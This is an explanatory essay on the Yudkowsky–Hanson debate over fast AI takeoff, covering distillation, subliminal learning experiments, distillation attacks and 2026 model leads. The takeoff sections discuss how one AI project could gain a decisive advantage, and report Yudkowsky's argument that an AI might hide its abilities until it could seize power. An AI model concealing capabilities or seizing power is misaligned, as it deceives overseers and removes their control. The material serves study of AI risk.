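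Language models also cast doubt on Yudkowsky's test for Cyc. A language model receives each token as an arbitrary number. If its developers had shuffled all the numbers consistently before training, it would have learned just as well, because it learns from how tokens occur together. A system can therefore learn a lot from arbitrary labels if it is trained on trillions of them in natural use. Cyc had far fewer, and people had arranged them in advance.

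Since 2024, developers have added a training stage more like AlphaGo Zero's. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In January 2025, DeepSeek tried it on a model, R1-Zero, without first putting it through a separate stage of training on worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. But R1-Zero started from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, whereas AlphaGo Zero had started from random settings.

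Reinforcement learning weakens a common objection from the early 2020s, that a model trained to imitate human writing could never go far beyond human ability. It also makes inherited human content less important for further progress in subjects with checkable answers. If developers find reliable ways to check work in many more fields, AI may come to depend much less on new human content, which would favour Yudkowsky's view. The first stage of training would still depend on existing human content.

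### A scorecard and its critics

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares the two men's predictions with what had happened since. It concludes that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and about AI arriving before brain emulation, while Hanson was right about the importance of computing power and about how easily AI projects would share improvements. It picks no winner on human content, but leans towards Hanson if language models are a better guide to general AI than AlphaGo Zero. It rates Hanson's record as slightly better overall.

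DeepMind's program mastered the video game StarCraft II after first training on human games. OpenAI's program mastered Dota 2 by playing itself, starting from random settings, although its programmers designed detailed rewards and scripted some of its choices. The post says both programs needed human data to get started, so this part of its evidence on content is weaker than it looks.

Several commenters thought the post misjudged what Hanson had expected. One argued that his admiration for Cyc showed he had expected each AI skill to need a lot of custom engineering, so the success of one simple design should count heavily against him. Another thought Hanson should win outright on content, because the most useful models relied so much on imitating human experts. This commenter favored Yudkowsky on short timelines and general designs, but Hanson on computing power, huge investment and large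 projects that sell their output to the world.

These readings differ partly because "content" can mean either separate parts that engineers build for separate skills or knowledge that many people have accumulated. Language models need much less of the first than Hanson expected, but an enormous amount of the second. Only the first requires a market of specialised suppliers. Any company with enough computers can collect the accumulated knowledge from the internet on its own.

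### Algorithms, data and computing power

The comparison counts most against Yudkowsky on hardware. He had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human one if somebody found the right program. Instead, modern AI took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that relied on older ideas. Its main advantage was that it ran on graphics chips, which made it possible to train a much larger network.

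According to one commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, better algorithms cut the computing operations needed to match AlexNet's performance about 44-fold between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Multiplied together, that is a gain of at least 440,000-fold. Algorithms supplied less than a third of it on a logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling equally. Another commenter objected that the 44-fold figure covers one narrow task and is weak evidence about algorithms in general. A third cited estimates for computer vision in which algorithmic gains ranged from about 1.3-fold to tenfold a year, against about fourfold for computing power. Given that range, either could have contributed more.

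The effect of data is harder to isolate, but DeepMind made a relevant comparison in 2022. It trained a model, Chinchilla, with about as much computing power as an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on most tests. Developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, so this algorithmic insight was a reason to use more content.

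Whether progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones also varies between systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as the result of a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A reader of *How Different AGI Software* gave figures for a program that had beaten the best human players at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program had gained about 400 rating points in a year, with a couple of changes adding 80 points each, a few adding 25 to 35, and the rest adding little. Two changes thus accounted for about two-fifths of the gain, which is more uneven than Hanson's general picture suggests, but no single breakthrough produced most of it.

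Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that computing power had contributed more than algorithms to progress in language models since 2012. Their figures imply that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. The ones they tested in small experiments together accounted for less than a tenfold improvement, and they estimated that the others they could identify contributed less than another factor of ten. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, whose advantage was modest in small models and grew as computing power increased.

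This finding bears on a thought experiment from the 2023 discussion, in which a commenter imagined sending either today's chips or today's research papers back to 2008 and expected the papers to speed up AI more. If the transformer's advantage depends on scale, the papers would have been much less useful to anyone with only 2008 computers. Readers would have had to believe in the idea enough to spend heavily on hardware before seeing much benefit.

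The transformer is the best recent example of the kind of powerful architectural insight that Yudkowsky expected. It did not give its inventors control of the field, because Google published it. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model within a year, and the paper's eight authors all eventually left Google, most of them to start or join other AI companies.

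## Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast that AIs would not specialise and trade

In his post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" of 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky ruled out an economy in which AIs specialise and trade much as people do. He also ruled out two paths for a single AI. He argued that AI projects would differ so much that one would gain little from another's work. Google's transformer later spread quickly to rival companies, partly because they were building the same general kind of network and could use the design directly.

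### The economy he ruled out

Yudkowsky described this economy as follows:

- No single AI does everything people do. A large and varied population of AIs match or exceed people, each in its own field. Within that field an AI has something like common sense and can handle situations its programmers did not foresee. Together the AIs may be more competent than any one person, but none of them is on its own.
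- The AIs trade knowledge, and even skills, widely.
- Machine intelligence improves itself rapidly, but only through the combined work of the AIs, their owners and the economy around them. No one participant could do it all.
- The gains spread to suppliers and trading partners around the world, including existing people and companies, although these may make up a shrinking part of the economy.
- Growth follows a compound-interest curve, as it does today, but with a substantially shorter doubling time.

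This was Yudkowsky's best guess at how Hanson thought AI would most likely develop, leaving brain emulation aside. He warned that he might be partly or entirely wrong, since Hanson had similarly misdescribed Yudkowsky's views.

He aimed his criticism mainly at the first two features. If each AI can do many jobs, it has less need of trading partners. If AIs cannot exchange what they learn, they don't benefit from each other's gains, and a leading AI can extend its lead.

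### Toasters without dishwashers

Yudkowsky thought that each human skill depends on many parts of the brain working together. The parts are specialised, but they pass their results to one another, as on a production line. An AI that matched people at biological research would need most of the machinery behind that skill, and the same machinery could learn other jobs. He thought a world of narrow but humanlike AIs would be as odd as a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

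Yudkowsky exempted from this forecast programs such as Deep Blue, which beat people at chess in an inhuman, specialised way. His argument applied to work that draws on several fields, plans far ahead in the real world, forms new hypotheses or uses very abstract ideas.

The argument concerns only the range of each AI's abilities. It would hold equally well with one general AI or a thousand, so Yudkowsky needed a further claim, the barrier to trade, to explain why one would outgrow the others.

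### Two minds and one apple

In 2008 a chess programmer could get databases of past games, but not what another program had learned from them. Yudkowsky called this processed knowledge "cognitive content". He observed that AI programmers sometimes imported raw data but almost never cognitive content, because it was easier to let a new program repeat the learning.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with an example of two AIs that run the same code and see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". They could match up one concept by looking at the same apple together, and many such matches might give them a common language. This would take work, and an immense amount of it if the AIs also had different architectures.

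The same problem applies to design improvements. An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code, so the improvement stays with the AI that made it, as do later improvements that build on it.

Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. AIs with a common code base might trade if their designers built them to, and superintelligences could probably translate between their different systems. A new general algorithm might also be worth selling, but the buyer would have to understand AI theory well enough to install it. For the world to be full of such buyers, they would have to reach that level before any one AI took off. Until then, he expected sharing to become harder as AIs grew more sophisticated, while cheaper computing made it easier to pass on the data and let each AI learn for itself.

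Yudkowsky based much of this forecast on the state of AI in 2008, when researchers at conferences on general AI were proposing many incompatible designs. He accepted that this might change, but thought that anyone who expected it to should explain why.

### From many designs to a few

In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson (2008) had argued that people should approach the distant future with ideas that have already proved useful on familiar things. In his reply to Yudkowsky, "Shared AI Wins" (6 December), he wrote that almost all other technologies start in a wide variety of styles. Some early cars, for example, ran on steam. As people learn what works, they settle on a few approaches, which become hard to displace because everyone gains from using what others use. Competitors concentrate on small variations, and those who stick with odd standards usually become marginal.

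Hanson therefore took the variety at AI conferences as a sign that the field was young. He expected commercial developers to try much harder than visionaries to match standards and share their work, and thought that "loners who start all over from scratch" would rarely beat groups that pooled their improvements. The shared content might come from Cyc (Lenat's hand-built database) or from brain emulations.

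In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby receives raw data or data its parents have processed. Hanson answered that it gets both, and that its genes also determine which patterns it looks for. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, except that it would start with less built in. Both men therefore thought a mind needed some initial structure, but they disagreed about how much it would then have to take from others.

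When Hanson quoted the scenario, he left out the specialised AIs, and he did not answer the toaster argument. His reply concerned only trade.

Hanson was right that designs would converge. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out, the field has settled on neural networks and, to a great degree, on the transformer. Anyone who finds or reads about a better transformer can use it for speech, text and images. Yudkowsky had already softened a little by 2011, when he noted that chess programmers had gained from sharing techniques. But two networks with the same design can still store what they know in different ways, as Yudkowsky argued with his example of an apple.

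### One general model or many specialists

Mathematics and programming are good tests of the toaster argument because specialised systems had a head start in both. In July 2024, two DeepMind programs that did only mathematics scored 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days. A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general model, scored 35, enough for gold. It read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the contest's time limit, although Google had given it extra training in mathematics.

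OpenAI reported a similar result for programming in February 2025. It had prepared one model specially for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and added hand-designed strategies for choosing which answers to submit. That system scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. OpenAI's later general model, o3, scored 395 points without those strategies, above the gold threshold, on the same problems and with the same limit on submissions. The advantage from specialising was smaller than one generation of general progress, though the comparison does not show that specialising was harmful, since o3 was also a stronger model.

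DeepSeek's two reasoning models allow a closer comparison, because the company built both on the same base model. It trained R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, and R1 on these and on general tasks such as writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Subject | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 78.8 |
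| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | open-ended requests | 53.6 | 92.3 |

The narrower model still did better on the olympiad and the science questions, so specialising brought some benefit, but it was much worse at nearly everything else a customer might want. R1 had more stages of training, which tilts the comparison somewhat in its favour, but it evidently gained its breadth without losing much ability in mathematics.

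R1 also did better in the social sciences and humanities than V3, DeepSeek's earlier general model built on the same base. DeepSeek had not expected this, and suggested that long reasoning helped the model understand the questions. Some spillover of this kind would follow from Yudkowsky's argument, although R1's training also included general material.

Narrow systems remain valuable where the task is unlike anything people do. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a specialist like Deep Blue, and Yudkowsky had allowed for such systems. But a biologist who wants help planning experiments or reading the literature uses a general model. The main American systems in 2026, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, are all general.

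### Passing on a skill as text

DeepSeek also tested whether it could transfer one model's skill to other companies' models. It used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples and trained six smaller models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. DeepSeek did not also train the students with reinforcement learning.

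For comparison, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, or adjustable settings, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size that had learned from R1's examples scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. It also scored higher than the model trained by reinforcement learning alone on programming (57.2% to 40.2%) and science (62.1% to 55.0%). The larger Llama model trained on R1's examples scored 70.0% on the AIME, so the skill had transferred to both model families.

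The transfer was also cheap. DeepSeek put the computing cost of creating its training examples at about $10,000, compared with $202,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Neither figure includes the base model, which cost far more. DeepSeek added that distillation alone might not surpass human ability, and that doing so could still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

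The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 without this kind of reasoning. It also beat GPT-4o on one programming test, but did much worse on another and on science. DeepSeek had in effect used a general model to help make a cheap specialist, mainly in mathematics. This is compatible with the toaster argument, since an economy that can make many goods can still build a factory that makes only one of them.

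Distillation poses a problem for Yudkowsky's argument about trade. The student model learns for itself from examples, much as he had said new programs would. But the examples contain a trained model's step-by-step reasoning, which is much closer to what he meant by cognitive content than raw data like a record of chess games. He had also expected that setting up a language for such exchanges would take an immense amount of work, but these models already share one because developers train them all on human writing.

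### A fondness for cats

A teacher's text can also pass on traits that no reader could find in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues named this "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw away any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
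3. They train a student on the remaining sequences, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal. It often says cats.

Cloud's group found that this largely required the teacher and the student to share a base model. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the apple argument. If two models store their concepts in the same way, a slight effect of "cat" on one model's numbers can push the other towards cats, but the same numbers should have little effect on a student that stores its concepts differently.

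Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, changed one shared property at a time. They used the small open Pythia models, some of which differ only in their random starting settings or the order of their training text. Control students learned from numbers produced by a teacher with no added preference. The table gives the share of students that ended up more likely to name the animal than every control student, and the typical gain among those students.

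| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting settings, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting settings, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

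The models in the first four rows all share one architecture and one body of training text. Changing the order of that text was enough to remove most of the effect. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that even two minds with identical code would not automatically understand each other's concepts. The last row is some evidence against his claim, because a weak signal did pass between different architectures.

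Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that used each number about as often. These still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. For Pythia, then, much of the effect came from how often the teacher used each number, and the order of the numbers mattered less.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a similar gap in larger models. They had a Qwen model with a preference for cats write a million sequences, then trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named it in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. However, Nief and colleagues could not produce subliminal learning with Llama at all, so Llama may simply be a poor student whichever model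 teaches it.

The size of the effect also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole network. The effect nearly vanished when they changed the instructions at the top of the conversation. One student model named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the instructions it had trained under and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training. Feng and colleagues confirmed that retraining the whole network on 25,800 sequences had almost no effect, but found that it passed on the preference when they used far more data.

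More data can also help a trait pass between model families. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher it was another model, such as GPT, and removed every mention of that name from its output. After training on 100,000 examples, a student from Google's Gemma family ranked GPT as its most likely identity. The same happened with all five identities tested, but preferences for animals and plants transferred only weakly.

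### Exchanging the insides

None of these experiments moved anything directly from inside one network to another. Attempts to do that succeed mainly between closely related networks. A common tool is the steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a network's internal activity to push it towards a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes tests with two variants of one OLMo model, one of which had extra training in reasoning. For ten traits, a vector from either variant made text that the other had written under that trait easier to predict. Vectors did not carry over in this way between different model families.

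Training a student on a teacher's outputs can also reproduce some of the teacher's internal state. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) biased a teacher by adding such a vector, and part of the vector then appeared in the same layers of the student.

The 2023 scorecard named Hanson "the clear winner" on trading cognitive content. Its evidence was that developers could attach a vision network to a language model, reuse one network's internal encodings for other tasks, and merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their settings. Several commenters disagreed. One said that exchanging knowledge between two language models was "approximately impossible" except by training on outputs. Another replied that averaging works for language models too, but agreed that the models must share a starting point and early training, which excludes most pairs of large models. A third suggested that developers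 had little reason to try, because large language models read nearly the same text and know nearly the same things.

Developers avoid the translation problem by copying the whole network. Alibaba and Meta had released the trained parameters of Qwen and Llama, so DeepSeek could start with everything those models had learned and add reasoning. It then released its own versions for others to build on. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked whether developers could buy any standard store of cognitive content off the shelf. Open-weight models provide one for free. They also fit his exception for AIs with a common code base, since all models built on Qwen are related to one another.

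### Lessons taken without permission

Hanson had pictured developers sharing by choice, but much of today's distillation takes place against the wishes of the company whose model is being distilled. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people with suspected links to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. When DeepSeek released R1, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

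Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, which AI companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects that rivals can use it to acquire another company's capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost.

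On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory that names six Chinese companies. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

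EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's newer figures, including more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba between May and July. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". The accusers are competitors and a rival government, and the article notes that their figures do not show how much of China's progress came from distillation. Still, the volumes are large enough to matter, because DeepSeek transformed models from two other families with 800,000 examples. It did, however, choose those examples carefully and could use its own model freely.

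The law may do little to stop distillation. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) asks whether, if nobody can hold copyright in an AI's outputs, distillation is theft or just learning. Technical barriers may do more. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's early results suggested that its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%.

Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This gives some support to Hanson's view of loners, although ByteDance could still draw on the field's published research.

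### General AIs that learn from one another

The economy that Yudkowsky ruled out has not appeared, and the part of his forecast about generality has held up well. Companies train one general model and adapt it, rather than assembling human-level ability from narrow AIs that each know one profession.

The half of the forecast about trade was right only in its narrowest form. Networks with different histories still cannot easily exchange their internal contents, as Yudkowsky expected, but he wrongly concluded from this that what an AI learned would not spread. Unrelated models pass on skills through text, companies pass whole networks to each other as files, and researchers share new methods in papers. His case for a single winner depended on this half of the forecast, because general ability gives no one a lasting lead if rivals can acquire it within months.

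Hanson therefore better predicted how widely AI would spread, though he expected the shared content to come from a source like Cyc. The sharing that developed is also less like trade than he imagined. Specialists trade because each makes something the others lack, whereas most distillation runs one way, from a leading company to those behind it. Followers can't begin until the leader lets others use its model, so they always start late. A company that kept its best model to itself, or improved it faster than others could copy it, could still pull ahead.

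## Head starts, from the Manhattan Project to today's AI companies

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. Projects that copy the leader arrive later, and how much the delay matters depends on what the leader can do in the meantime. To answer the question, Bostrom therefore compares the leading project's head start over the next one with the duration of the takeoff.

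### Six months ahead

Bostrom measured a takeoff against a few fixed levels. The "human baseline" is what a typical adult can do with the information and tools available in rich countries. The "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. The "crossover" is the point during the takeoff after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely.

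In a fast takeoff, the leading project would probably finish before any other had started its own. In a slow one, several projects would be taking off at the same time, and those behind could copy or steal from the leader, or join forces. A moderate takeoff could lead to either situation.

If a project has a six-month lead and the transition lasts ten years, the runner-up is 95% of the way through when the leader finishes. If the transition lasts six weeks, the leader finishes about twenty weeks before the runner-up begins. If the transition multiplies capability by 1,000 at a steady exponential rate, and the runner-up follows the same path six months later, then while both are in transition the leader is 1,000<sup>L/T</sup> times as capable as the runner-up, where L is the lead and T is the length of the transition.

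| Length of transition | Leader's greatest advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.4 times |
| 5 years | 2 times |
| 2 years | 5.6 times |
| 1 year | 32 times |
| 6 months or less | 1,000 times |

The thousandfold gain and the fixed lead are only illustrations. Spies, published papers and distillation shorten a lead, while secrecy or faster self-improvement may lengthen it.

### Bombs, satellites and spacecraft

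Bostrom drew up a table of when various countries first had strategically important technologies, mostly nuclear weapons and rockets, to get a rough idea of how long leads usually last. Four of these races went as follows.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months | Britain, 1957 |
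| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | under 1 month | China, 2003 |

If AI projects are spaced like these, a takeoff of a few days or weeks would usually have one winner, and a takeoff of ten years usually would not. The lags are less exact than they look because they depend on what counts as the same achievement, a problem that also arises with AI benchmarks. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was a cruder design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage weapon until November 1955, three years after the United States. The first American in space made only a suborbital flight, and another nine months passed before an American orbited the Earth.

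The longest of the four leads would also have been longer if Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, had not passed on its designs. Four years of nuclear monopoly did not make the United States a singleton, because it had few bombs at first and its leaders had moral, political and practical reasons not to try. Bostrom thought an AI might lack such restraints. For example, it might not have to fear a rebellion in its own ranks, or settle for a comfortable share of the world when it could have all of it.

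Weapons may be the wrong comparison. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks who won the race for electricity. Perhaps Thomas Edison did, but he only got rich, and today every developed country has electricity. Bostrom's examples suit a technology that its owner can use against rivals within weeks, but a head start of a year or two hardly matters for one like electricity, whose benefits arrived over decades as houses were wired.

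### Faster than everyone else put together

Hanson answered the book in "I Still Don't Get Foom", a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias. He still could not accept that a single project might start with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and within weeks be able to take over the rest.

Hanson argued that a project can only grow faster than the world if it innovates faster than the world. The rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to improve software, and its tools are getting better too. If better software helps people write better software, that feedback works for everyone. A project that keeps its discoveries to itself loses the sales that would have paid for its growth. Hanson noticed that the civilization baseline in Bostrom's graph is flat, as though everyone else made no progress during the takeoff.

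Hanson then argued that a mind that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. A much better mind would therefore need thousands of improvements, far more than a project on the scale of the first atomic bombs or rockets could make. He compared Bostrom's reader to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. Such a person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

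Hanson allowed one exception, which was that brain emulations might bring a sudden gain because an emulation that almost works is of little use. In a later restatement, which Muehlhauser reproduces, he added theft to the ways a small AI team might win. The team would have to become better at stealing or innovating than the whole world economy, which would also be innovating and guarding against thieves.

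The argument is sound against the project Hanson described, but his description is out of date. He wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and it has already done so in many fields. The leading AI companies also aren't small. They control a large part of the world's AI chips and employ many of its best researchers, so a leader today would need a much smaller relative advantage to outpace everyone else. But Hanson's point about feedback still holds, because a company whose AI speeds up research by half gains little on a rival whose AI does the same.

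### A slightly worse version first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) without relying on emulations or thousands of modules. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI first. That version would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the extremely powerful AI would. When the extremely powerful AI arrived, rivals and governments would already be using something nearly as good.

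Under the test Christiano proposed, a takeoff is slow if world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This is "slow" only by comparison, and AI would affect the world sooner than in a fast takeoff, because the weaker versions would matter too. The same reasoning applies to recursive self-improvement, since some AI will be mediocre at improving AI before any AI is very good at it. Even so, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

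In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in a discussion that he and Christiano later published. He granted that a slightly worse version nearly always exists, but denied that it must have nearly as large an effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He knew of no digital currency that, a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of the human impact.

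Christiano's essay answered the argument from chimpanzees. He argued that evolution never selected them for doing science or building tools, so a small change could release a great deal of unused potential. AI companies do select for usefulness, and they would find such a change early. Alexander, in his summary *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales leap once it has one, but a firm that cared about profit would never have gone without one. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a modest change in design can open up many fields at once.

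Another reason he distrusted economic output as a warning sign was that regulators can delay a self-driving car or a vaccine for years, but an AI seizing power would not need their approval. An AI might also hide its abilities, and if it could conceal only 95% of what it did, it would wait until it could conceal everything before acting. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend until it ended abruptly.

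Alexander thought both men kept relying on comparisons that suited them, and he was convinced that the chimpanzee example should not count for much. Christiano's view of the order of events has held up better since then, because weaker systems did come first and people did use them on a large scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at more than $65 billion, much of it from coding and agents. But world output has shown nothing close to the four-year doubling, which is also what Yudkowsky said he expected.

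A gradual takeoff would not rule out a single winner. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, disputes the usual view that steady growth, trade and stolen technology keep many competitors close together. If technology begins to advance ten times as fast, a one-year lead is equivalent to what a ten-year lead used to be, and an army ten years out of date is at a serious disadvantage. The leader can also buy or copy others' discoveries while keeping its own secret.

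### How far apart the companies are

None of these arguments shows how long the lead is, and by 2026 several groups were trying to measure it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that the October 2026 scores were close together: 169 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 168 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch estimated in September that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the three-point gap between these models equals two to three months of progress.

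On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, a jump of five points, or about four months of ordinary progress. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, treats the two as joint leaders. Nobody could build a model of that size in eight days, so OpenAI must have been working on its own all along. The gap between the release dates is therefore weak evidence of which company was ahead in the laboratory, or by how much.

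Who leads also depends on the test. When GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. Index scores are also revised. Lee reported overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, compared with 169 and 166 in October. These revisions are as large as the gaps between companies, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one company is ahead.

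### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models lag closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to the day the weights of a model with the same score became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
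| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

These figures slightly understate how far behind the followers are, because a lag is shortest on release day and grows daily until the next model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. It was still the best open model, about three months ahead of Amazon Ergo, the best American one. China therefore leads in open models, and the American lead is limited to closed ones.

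The lag of open models behind the frontier shows no clear trend. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated from one popular index and found that the gap would close on that date. Dborin did not believe the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The date has now come, and Raschka, using a related index, found a gap of three months. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the gap at about four months.

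The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity, where a lead has obvious military uses. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as the closed models of March and April 2026, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Other comparisons between China and the United States use percentages. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported in ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), China's performance shortfall fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3% by October. A percentage of a test score is difficult to interpret, since the last few per cent may be the hardest to gain.

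Benchmarks may also make the followers look closer than they are. Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging every model by one fixed set of tests, because each test reflects the period when it was written. They add that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, whatever its scores, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic rich. But when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, the open models struggled even with well-defined tasks that the best closed models handled well.

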